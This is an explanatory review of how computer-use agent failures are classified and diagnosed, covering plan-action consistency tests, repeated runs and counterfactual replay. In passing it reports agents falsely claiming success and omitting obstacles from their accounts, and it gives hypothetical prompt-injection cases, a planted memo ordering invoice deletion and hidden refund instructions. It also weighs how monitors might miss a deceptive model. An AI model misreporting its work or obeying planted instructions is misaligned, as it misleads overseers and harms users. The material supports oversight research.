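| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | 122 | One | Wrong coordinates or control, 7.4% | Verification and feedback, 39.3% |
| *CUADebug* | 184 | One | Perception, 19.6%; grounding and interaction, 13.6% | Reasoning and control, 59.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 63 | One | Visual or action execution, 3.2% | Intent or limits of capability, 57.1% |
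| Zhou and colleagues | 80 | One | No separate class | Carrying out the workflow, 61.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,263 | One | Misreading the video, 5.5% | State control, 51.4% |
| *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, OSWorld runs | About 258 | Several | Misreading the screen, 73.1%; grounding, 27.5% | Cognitive failure, 82.6% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in how studies define their classes. Zhou and colleagues sorted every on-screen failure into two groups, according to whether the agent could not find its way to the right control (38.7%) or could not carry out the workflow. They divided failures to check the result between these groups, so the audit's largest group does not appear separately in their chart. They warn that the two often overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it does not know the workflow, and that the proportions are only a coarse summary. Studies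 also classify forgetting differently, with the audit placing lost information under execution and *CUADebug* placing memory loss under reasoning.

The number of labels per run matters at least as much. In the visual-memory study, the four rates for OSWorld add up to about 250%, so a typical failed run had two or three labels. *OSReward* also allows several labels per run, and its annotators tagged reasoning or planning errors in 86% of failed runs. That figure doesn't establish that these errors came first, or that better reasoning or planning would have saved the runs.

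Agents also fail in different ways under the same classification rules. In *CUADebug*, grounding and interaction errors caused 11 of 125 failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet (9%), 6 of 29 by Gemini 2.5 Pro (21%) and 8 of 30 by Qwen 3.5 (27%). The difference is more extreme in Chen and colleagues' data. Their largest class, state control, covers invalid actions and changes that the agent evidently meant to make on the website but did not. All 598 labelled failures of one small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fell into this class. Without that model, the class shrinks from 51.4% of failures to 7.7%, and the most common problem becomes choosing a web page item that does not fit the request.

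The mix of failure types can change with the task, even for the same agent. Chen and colleagues ran the same models on the same websites with the same final goals, but varied how the agent learned what the user wanted. With full written instructions, none of 82 labelled failures by four models involved an unclear or outdated idea of the user's intent. When requests and video arrived during the run, 91 of 260 did. Screen layout has a similar effect on clicking. The visual-memory study used GPT-5.4-mini on both benchmarks and found a grounding error rate of 27.5% on OSWorld but 70.0% on WebForge, a web benchmark whose pages have many small targets.

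Zhan and colleagues tested how much the wording of requests contributed to failures. Some participants had described a problem without naming an action, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." When the researchers rewrote 100 requests as short instructions with the same meaning, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61. This is better evidence of a cause than a rater's label because it shows what happens when the supposed cause is removed. Their largest class of failures would have been weak evidence by itself, since it combines misunderstood requests with searches for functions that the app does not offer.

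A similar test by Zhou and colleagues had the opposite result. Most of the failures they labelled were in carrying out workflows, but giving GPT-5.4 detailed instructions, with menu paths and confirmations, raised its success rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it cut the average time by about a fifth. So not knowing the workflow explained little of the failure, even though "workflow failure" described what went wrong on the screen.

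Most of this evidence also comes from older agents. The audit took its web runs from a collection published in 2025, and two of the three agents in *CUADebug* date from that year. Only Chen and colleagues include models from autumn 2026, and the best of these failed too rarely to give stable shares for each type of error. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 94% of the 200 tasks with written instructions. The researchers could label four of its 12 failures, two as wrong-item errors and two as state-control errors. The lowest figure in the table, 3.2%, is also imprecise because it represents two of 63 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 11%.

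Where raters gave one label per run, failures of understanding, planning or checking usually outnumbered clicking failures, and the exceptions involve a weak agent. This is a reason to look beyond clicks when an agent fails, but an organisation can't plan from these counts. To find out how often its own agent misclicks, it has to label that agent's runs, with two readers and a written rule for borderline cases. When the readers disagree, recording the cause as unknown is more honest than forcing a choice.

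### What the record needs to contain

Ezell and colleagues group the information that investigators need into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Because some of this information is private, they distinguish what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

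Within the activity log, pairs of screenshots from before and after each action are especially useful. In one *CUADebug* case, a user wanted barely visible slide numbers turned red. The agent meant to select the text, but its single click selected the frame around it. It then applied the formatting and reported success, but the number stayed grey. The final screen shows that something failed, and the screenshots from before and after the click show that the agent selected the frame instead of the text. On the largest group of runs, a debugging model did better when it inspected such pairs step by step than when it read the whole record at once. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact matches on subtype and step rose from 11.2% to 19.6%. Results on the smaller groups were mixed.

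Tool records can show that a failure was not the agent's fault. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order system rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading only the conversation would conclude that the agent had misunderstood the customer or planned badly, because the rejection appears only in the tool's reply.

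Other causes lie outside the run. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator would have needed both the new prompt and the earlier version to find the cause. The record should include the exact model version for the same reason, but this detail is easy to lose. The auditors of the 150 runs urge benchmark makers to publish screenshots, tool output, timestamps and changes of state, but they kept only the family name of the Claude model that did their labelling, not its exact version.

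An agent's account of the run cannot replace these records. The most common mistake among *OSReward*'s judges was to accept an unfinished task as complete, typically because the agent claimed to have finished. Agents also leave things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A reader who has the tool output can see that a file was missing even if the agent doesn't mention it.

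## Comparing the agent's stated plan with its action

An agent might write that it will press the archive icon in March's row, but then click the bin in April's. A program can look for contradictions like this across thousands of steps, far more than people could label by hand. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed a test that does this for agents operating phone apps. It separates steps where the plan was wrong from steps where the plan was right but the action did not follow it.

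### How the test works

The test uses recorded tasks in which each step has a screenshot and a reference action, which is treated as correct. The agent receives the user's instruction and the screenshot, then writes its reasoning and outputs an action. A second model, the evaluator, reads that reasoning without seeing the agent's action and outputs the action the reasoning implies. The evaluator also gets the screenshot and any history, because a phrase such as "the confirm button below" is not enough on its own to identify the button.

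A program then compares both actions with the reference. An action matches if its type (such as a click or a scroll) and its details both agree, with some tolerance for position. One click 50 pixels from the reference point counted as an exact match.

For step n, let cₙ be the written reasoning, f(cₙ) the action the evaluator infers from it, aₙ the action the agent took and rₙ the reference. Over N steps, the four measures are:

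- **Exact match:** EMₙ = 1 if aₙ = rₙ, and 0 otherwise. The average over all steps is the share of right actions.
- **Ground-truth alignment:** GTAₙ = 1 if f(cₙ) = rₙ, and 0 otherwise. The average is the share of right plans.
- **Execution gap:** EG = (1/N) Σ GTAₙ(1 − EMₙ), the share of steps with a right plan and a wrong action.
- **Reasoning gap:** RG = (1/N) Σ EMₙ(1 − GTAₙ), the share of steps with a right action and a wrong plan.

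Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with these results:

| | Action right | Action wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan right | 60 | 15 (execution gap) | 75 |
| Plan wrong | 5 (reasoning gap) | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The agent's plans are right 75% of the time and its actions 65% of the time. Of its 35 wrong actions, 15 followed a right plan, so better planning would not have prevented those 15.

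The difference between the two totals always equals the execution gap minus the reasoning gap, here 10 points. The totals can therefore be similar even when plans and actions often disagree. On one dataset, the model UI-TARS-1.5-7B got 76.1% of actions and 76.2% of plans right, but in 10.9% of steps only one of the two matched the reference.

Execution gaps resemble slips, but the test does not record every slip as an execution gap. Suppose the agent misreads April's row as March's. If it writes "archive the March invoice" and clicks in April's row, the test records an execution gap. If it writes "archive the invoice in the second row", which is April's, the plan itself is wrong, and the step falls in the bottom right cell with planning mistakes and goal errors.

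### Results for phone agents

Dong and colleagues tested six open models on three datasets of phone tasks: AITZ (4,724 steps), CAGUI (4,516 steps, in Chinese apps) and AndroidControl (10,161 steps). Each cell below gives the execution gap and then the reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps. UI-TARS-7B appears twice because its developers released versions trained with two different methods.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
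|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

Plans were right more often than actions in 14 of the 18 model-dataset pairs. The largest execution gaps came from models working on CAGUI without training on similar Chinese apps. They often named the right next step but failed to carry it out on an unfamiliar screen. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which had such training, had a small execution gap there but a reasoning gap of 8.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that training had taught it to go from screen to action without using the written reasoning.

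In a comparison of UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl, both gaps shrank as the models grew, but the execution gap was still above 10% in the 72B model. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where the 7B versions have gaps of about 9.2% on the same dataset. Size did not consistently help in the GUI-Owl family, whose larger model had the bigger execution gap on AITZ. The safest conclusion is that larger models still had execution gaps, though the exact rate is uncertain.

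### Newer measurements

These were open models from 2025, and most later measurements of the same mismatch also come from fairly small open models. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same version of Qwen3.5-9B in two ways, one using a method built on this test and the other using standard training that rewarded only correct actions. After standard training, the agent's actions matched its plans in 83.7% of the 8,218 steps that the paper's rules could judge.

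Nearly all the disagreements, 1,279 of 1,339, were about the type of action or the direction of a swipe. In one case, the agent wrote that it would tap a visible plus button and then issued a command to launch an app. Only 19 disagreements were about coordinates, but this count is a poor measure of how often the agent missed its target, because the rules compared positions only when the plan gave coordinates and allowed an error of 14% of the screen's diagonal. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that is about 370 pixels, so a tap on the neighbouring icon would still count as matching the plan.

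In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 108 mismatches from a phone agent and found that 66 involved the wrong type of action and 40 the wrong target. Checking clicks for accuracy would miss the larger group, since an agent can take the wrong type of action without aiming badly.

How researchers extract the plan can change the result as much as the choice of agent. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the decision each model stated with the one it made. A simple program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found contradictions in 26.4% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 decisions it could parse. When Wang had the model state its decision on a labelled line, the figure fell to 0.7%. The free text often mentioned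 several options, and the program tended to pick the wrong one.

Screen agents raise the same difficulty. Under Cai and colleagues' rules, a mention of an app's "Home" tab can count as a plan to press the phone's Home key. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also used keyword rules in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, and found that Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted its own reasoning in 59.3% of steps. Unless those rules are checked, nobody can tell how much of that figure reflects the agent rather than errors in the rules. Asking an agent to name its next action and target on a separate line would remove some of the doubt. Clicks would still be less reliable than poker decisions, because a screen agent has to find the button, while a poker player only has to output a word such as "call".

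For large models, the closest evidence concerns related abilities. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognised that they needed a tool and whether they then called it. In the instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B, recognising the need without calling the tool was more common than the reverse by 42.6 percentage points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points. Reasoning before acting may close much of this kind of gap, though the small difference could also mean that both mismatches were common and about equally frequent.

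*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) scores each desktop action by whether it advances the task. Most recent models did well on clicks, and a newer Claude Opus model made progress with 92.5% of them, up from 86.3% for Opus 4.7. The remaining 7.5% can include accurate clicks on the wrong button as well as misplaced clicks, so it doesn't measure execution errors alone.

### Errors in the evaluator and the reference

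To validate their evaluator, Dong and colleagues had two experts judge whether the reasoning implied the reference action in each of 1,800 sampled steps. They discarded the 369 steps, about a fifth of the sample, on which the experts disagreed or at least one could not decide. On the rest, the evaluator agreed with the experts 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The discarded steps are likely to be those with the vaguest reasoning, so the evaluator's accuracy on all steps is probably lower. The published gaps include such steps.

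Errors of this size can distort the results considerably. In the 100-step example, suppose the evaluator misjudged one plan in ten in every cell of the table. The measured execution gap would barely change, from 15 to 15.5 steps, but the reasoning gap would more than double, from 5 to 10.5. This is because the evaluator would wrongly reject six of the 60 good plans that led to good actions.

The evaluator's actual errors were not spread so evenly. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, the evaluator disagreed with the experts in 21% of the retained cases. Evenly spread errors would have produced a reasoning gap of at least 13%, but the measured gap was 2.9%. One possible explanation is that the evaluator too often counted vague reasoning as correct. It has access to the screen, so it may pick the right button even when the agent never stated which one to click. If the agent then clicked the wrong button,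 the test would record an execution gap that might not exist.

The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, was also one of the six agents tested. A model may interpret its own phrasing more easily than another model's, or miss its own errors because the weaknesses that caused them also affect its evaluation. There is no clear sign of bias towards its own outputs, and its lowest accuracy, 77%, came from evaluating its own reasoning on AITZ. An evaluator from outside the group would have avoided this concern.

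Some gaps are recorded because the comparison is strict. In Dong and colleagues' example of a reasoning gap, the agent was looking for podcasts in a newspaper's app. It wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back key, which was the reference action. The test counted the plan as wrong, though both buttons would probably have taken the user back.

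Comparing each step with a single reference action can also make a sensible step look wrong. Another agent had to find the best-rated table lamp on a shop's website, where a pop-up offered a discount. The agent planned to close the pop-up first and clicked to close it. The reference action was a click near the top of the page, so the test marked both the plan and the action as wrong.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the action

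A reasoning gap occurs when the agent takes the right action although its text implied another one. Some reasoning gaps are evaluator errors, but genuine ones show that the text does not always determine the action. An overseer who read only the reasoning in those steps would have expected a different click.

Several experiments show that an agent's written reasoning often affects its action. Qu and colleagues held an agent's reasoning fixed and sampled its action many times, and at most steps the samples clustered tightly around one choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved around a simple grid world, and editing their reasoning strongly changed which move they preferred. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that in a task where agents kept track of locks, their actions followed what they had just written. Notes from earlier steps could mislead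 because the state had changed, so a plan an agent wrote ten clicks ago is poor evidence about its current plan.

Other results show the limits of that influence. In the grid world, preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last sentences may have added little to the decision. Written reasoning also matters more in some tasks than in others, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) attributes partly to task difficulty. The paper also cites an earlier finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

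Cai and colleagues examined 23 steps in which the agent with the standard training had written a valid plan and then wrongly launched an app. They gave the agent the same screen and plan again and had it produce only the action. It chose the right action in 13 cases. Some improvement on a second attempt is unsurprising, because they had picked these steps for the agent's failures. But the plan was the same both times, so it alone cannot explain the original error.

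Making an agent write more may not make it safer, because written reasoning can lower its accuracy. When Qu and colleagues turned off GUI-Owl-7B's written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 86.3% on AndroidControl steps with detailed instructions. Reasoning helped on steps where the agent was unreliable but hurt on steps it could already do. For routine clicks, then, written reasoning may make the log easier to audit but cause more errors.

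### Checking agreement without a reference action

An overseer watching a live run has no reference action to check against, because finding the right action is the agent's job. The overseer can only compare the agent's action with its stated plan. This comparison can show that the two conflict, but not which one is right.

Qu and colleagues measured how useful that comparison is. Three judge models each read the agent's reasoning and inferred the intended action 32 times, and a vote within and then across the models settled the answer. On 648 steps that the researchers had picked by hand, half of them consistent, this method judged consistency correctly 89.8% of the time. They then applied it to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B and used reference actions only to score the results:

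| | Action right | Action wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and action agree | 5,531 | 1,976 | 73.7% |
| Plan and action disagree | 456 | 2,037 | 18.3% |

Disagreement between the plan and the action was a strong warning sign. An overseer who stopped the agent at every disagreement would have interrupted a quarter of its steps and caught 51% of its wrong actions. The other 1,976 wrong actions matched the plan, so the overseer would have missed them.

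A warning is less likely to be correct when the agent makes fewer mistakes. GUI-Owl-7B was wrong in 40% of these steps. If an agent were right 95% of the time and the check had the same rates of detection and false alarm, then in 1,000 steps it would catch about 25 of the 50 wrong actions and stop about 72 right ones. Roughly three in four alarms would be false. The check would also need 96 judge outputs for every step.

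The checker also has to locate things on the screen, so it can make the same kind of error as the agent. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a guardrail model that mistook a click on the "Slide" menu for a click on "Window" and flagged a correct action as misaligned. A flag may therefore mean that the agent misclicked, that its reasoning was vague, or that the checker misread the coordinates.

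A check that needs less computation ignores coordinates and looks for cases where the agent says it will change its approach but doesn't. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) monitored a desktop agent built on qwen3.7-plus. One of its signals, the "say-do gap", occurs when the agent writes that it will try something else and then repeats one of its last three actions. Run length alone predicted failure with a score of 0.794, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the say-do gap and two related signals raised the score only to 0.797.

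The most striking mismatches came at the end of a run. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success. In one of those 64, the agent had written that it should declare the task infeasible. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

### Why wrong plans and goal errors pass

If an agent does what it planned, a mistake in the plan produces no mismatch between plan and action. In a document-editing task, Kumar and colleagues' agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content in the plan, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the bad run from the good one. The researchers' signals did little better than chance at separating failures that a better plan would fix from other failures.

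Cai and colleagues found the same problem in individual steps. They compared two trained versions of their agent on 24 steps where both did what they had written. One version's plan was right for the task in 13 of these steps and the other's in 18, so many plans were wrong even though the actions matched them.

Rewarding an agent only for matching its action to its stated plan can make it fail at most ordinary steps. Hu and colleagues tried this on a mix of ordinary and altered steps. In the altered steps, something blocked the screen or the request no longer fitted what was on it, and the right response was usually to go back or stop. The agent chose the right type of action in 98.2% of the altered steps but completed only 5.7% of the ordinary ones, compared with 65.6% when most of the reward was for correct actions. It had probably learned to say it would stop or go back, and then do so.

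Comparing the plan with the action misses goal errors for the same reason. Suppose the user asks the agent to archive the March invoice, but a note in an invoice's memo line tells it to delete the newest one. The agent writes that it will delete the April invoice, clicks that invoice's bin icon and confirms. Every action matches its plan, so the comparison finds no error. Dong and colleagues' full test would mark both the plan and the action as wrong, but only because its reference action comes from the user's task. An overseer without that reference has to compare the plan with the user's request.

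## Repeating a run and changing one step

An action log covers a single run. If an agent deleted the April invoice and its written plan matched the click, an investigator may not be able to tell from the log whether the agent would do it again, or what would have stopped it. An investigator who can rerun the task can repeat it unchanged to see how much the outcome varies, or change one step and let the agent continue to see whether that step made a difference.

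### Consistent and inconsistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, repeated tasks many times to learn whether AI models fail by consistently producing the wrong outcome or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average outcome is from the right one, and variance measures how widely single outcomes scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the tasks in a set:

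error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model errs in the same way every time, and 1 if no part of its error is consistent.

Suppose an agent tries to archive the March invoice in 20 separate runs, all from the same starting state. Two checks each score every run 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks this way, using software tests as the checks. If a check passes in a fraction p of runs, its mean squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p).

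| Check | Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March's invoice is in the archive | 18 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| No other invoice has changed | 4 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Both checks together | | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 28% |

Most of this agent's error is consistent, because it damaged another invoice in 16 of the 20 runs.

On a single pass-or-fail check, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate p, since p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. An agent that deletes the wrong invoice in one run out of 20 therefore has an error-incoherence of 95% on that check, whatever the cause. For such a rare harm, the measure gives no information beyond the failure rate.

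### What repeated questions showed

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks, none of which involved operating a screen, included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bug fixes in real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

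Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Harder questions also take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, in a noisy trend. Averaging several answers from o4-mini cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Agents can rarely average over attempts this way, because they usually can't undo their actions and try again.

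They concluded that advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. Critics accepted much of the data but disputed that conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected that the technical measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense, since a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also thought the results on model size were mixed and leaned against the claim that larger models are less coherent.

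One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the last author, said that the team had revised its blog post, but he defended the paper and called the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that link but suggests that it arises because a short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

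Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the paper's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size. They also argue that variance need not indicate incoherence, because a question may be ambiguous, so that different runs interpret it differently, or the model may have no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions designed to avoid both problems and asked each model every question 20 times. A judge model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so they hardly ever contradicted themselves.

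An ambiguous request can lead to a goal error if the agent misreads it. Suppose half the runs take "the March invoice" to mean the invoice dated March, and half take it to mean the invoice for March's work. The outcomes vary, but each run may carry out its own reading competently. A clearer request would make the runs agree, but better aim or planning would not.

### Repeated runs on a desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated whole tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. GPT-5, using a harness called Agent S3, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. So the same agent, given the same request, sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly four tasks in ten.

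They looked for the source of this variation by changing one condition at a time. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan refined over two rounds of earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

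Clarifying the instructions helped all three models. The researchers used the scoring scripts to write the clarifications, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the checker tests. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude, perhaps because Claude tends to solve tasks with code, and the model that compared the runs had trouble detecting the code's effects.

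Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' output, which made two of them more reliable and the third less reliable. For all three, the share of tasks completed in every one of three runs was still lower than the average success rate, so some of the variation must have come from elsewhere, such as the timing of the screen.

These results also allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence. For a task with success rate p, requiring three successes in a row instead of one lowers the probability of success by p − p³, which is between one and two times the variance p(1 − p). GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs on the original tasks and in all three runs 45.4% of the time, a drop of 12.2 points. Variance therefore accounted for between 6.1 and 12.2 of its 42.4 points of error, or 14% to 29%. The estimates for the other two models are almost the same.

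So most of the error was consistent, even though many tasks had mixed results. A task that the agent fails in eight out of ten runs counts mainly as bias. Some of the consistency may also come from the benchmark, since a faulty checker rejects every run.

### Why consistency does not identify the type

It is tempting to treat inconsistent failures as slips and consistent ones as goal errors, but every type of error can take either form:

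| Type | Same failure in every run | Failure in some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual slip | The archive and bin icons look alike at the screenshot's resolution, so the agent always confuses them | The icon is tiny, and clicks land on either side of its edge |
| Lapse | Each summary of the earlier steps drops the same constraint | The summaries differ, and only some drop it |
| Planning mistake | The agent always believes that the bin merely hides a row | The agent chooses among several plans, one of which fails |
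| Goal error | The agent always obeys a note on the page telling it to delete the newest invoice | The agent obeys the note in 3 runs out of 20 |

An agent that misreads the icon every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, the value that Hägele and colleagues associate with systematic misalignment. An agent that obeys an attacker's note in 3 runs out of 20 would score 85% on a check for unwanted deletions. The second agent is easier to mistake for one that is merely unreliable, even though an attacker can repeat the attempt until it works.

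A hidden goal creates a similar problem. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome that people do not want. RobertM replied to a commenter that such models could "look 'incoherent' but friendly while you're measuring them". The bias would show up only if the repeated runs included situations where the model would act on its goal, and repeating one task in one test environment may never produce them.

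A fault acquired in training can also make behaviour less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code, and found them much less consistent than ordinary models. When they asked one of these models 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Erratic behaviour is therefore poor evidence against a training fault.

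Repeating a run shows how often a failure occurs, but ruling out a rare failure takes many runs. If an agent completes 20 runs without deleting anything it shouldn't, its true rate of wrongful deletions could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the agent fails only sometimes, a successful second attempt reveals little about the cause, even when the investigator changed something first, because the agent might have succeeded anyway.

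### Why a label needs an experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone labeling a failure from a finished log cannot tell whether the labeled problem caused the failure or only accompanied it. They cite an earlier study of multi-agent systems, which found that failures to verify the work are also frequent in successful runs. A skipped check may therefore not explain why a particular run failed.

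They want anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in the run to test that claim. The investigator restores a working state from the middle of the run, changes only the suspected cause in the history the agent sees, and lets the same agent continue. This is a form of counterfactual replay, the general method of restoring a run to an earlier state, changing one thing, and continuing the run to see whether the outcome changes.

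Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to edit the history. An investigator can repair an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert an error where none occurred. Repairing an error suits a suspected lapse. For example, if a summary dropped the user's instruction, the investigator can restore it and check whether the agent follows it.

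Few studies have repeated an agent's run and changed one step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

### Finding the step that decided the outcome

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can change a chosen step in five ways: have the agent choose its action again, force a particular action, replace what the agent observed, edit the history, or switch to another model. After any change, the agent continues by itself. Because its output varies, the software repeats the continuation many times to estimate the probability of a bad outcome, with a confidence interval.

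Having the agent choose again at one step changes only that choice, so it measures how much the rest of the run depended on it. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. A reader of the log might blame the step that issued the refund, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

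Locating that decision takes care because an agent that chooses again at an early step also makes all its later choices again, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's rule is to pick the last step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, since the run is bound to fail after that.

Some failures require two errors. Suppose an agent opens the wrong invoice and later ignores a warning, and neither error alone would have done harm. If it makes each error 30% of the time, both occur in 9% of fresh attempts. Keeping both errors raises the chance of failure from 9% to 100%, a total effect of 0.91. Shah's procedure, applied to each step separately, would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total. Shah therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other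 steps. In a simulated case with a true total of 0.91, this method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third step.

Shah validated the software only on simulated processes with known answers, and the demonstrations used mock tools. The software has not yet been tested on locating a decisive click in a long desktop run.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

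Canale and Soulis (2026) ran a larger test in *ReplayRCA*. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and send emails through typed tool calls. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from agents that consistently failed these tasks. Thirteen models each read the complete log of a failed run and named one step to change and one replacement action. The software restored the state before that step and carried out the replacement, and the original agent continued on its own five times.

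Each diagnosis also had a control, in which the software repeated the agent's original action at the same step and let it continue five times. If Y is 1 for a successful continuation and 0 for a failed one, the score for replacing action a with action a′ at step t is

causal repair = average Y(t, a′) − average Y(t, a)

In the control, the software restarted runs at randomly chosen steps and changed nothing, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a worthless diagnosis would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

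The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points on causal repair, and the worst scored 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs, perhaps because these contained several independent mistakes.

In one failed run, the agent had issued several refunds for late deliveries and sent the customer an email that failed the final check. Nine models rewrote the email, after which four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one in the control. Two others intervened nine steps earlier by having the agent look up an order, after which three continuations succeeded, compared with none in the control. With only five tries on each side, that difference could easily be chance. Another model made matters worse by changing the amount of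 the last refund. All five of its continuations failed, while three of the five controls succeeded.

Agreement between diagnosers was a weak guide to whether a repair would work. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular among the other models in 87% of the runs. It would have ranked first by agreement, but it ranked eighth by causal repair. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose every run again, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and its score on a typical run changed by 21 points. A single model's diagnosis of a single incident is therefore a hypothesis to test, even if the model does well on average.

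Explaining a failure is also a somewhat different skill from preventing one. In a second experiment, models watched runs in progress and could replace one irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 points in hindsight to 30.6 points live on the same 62 runs. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

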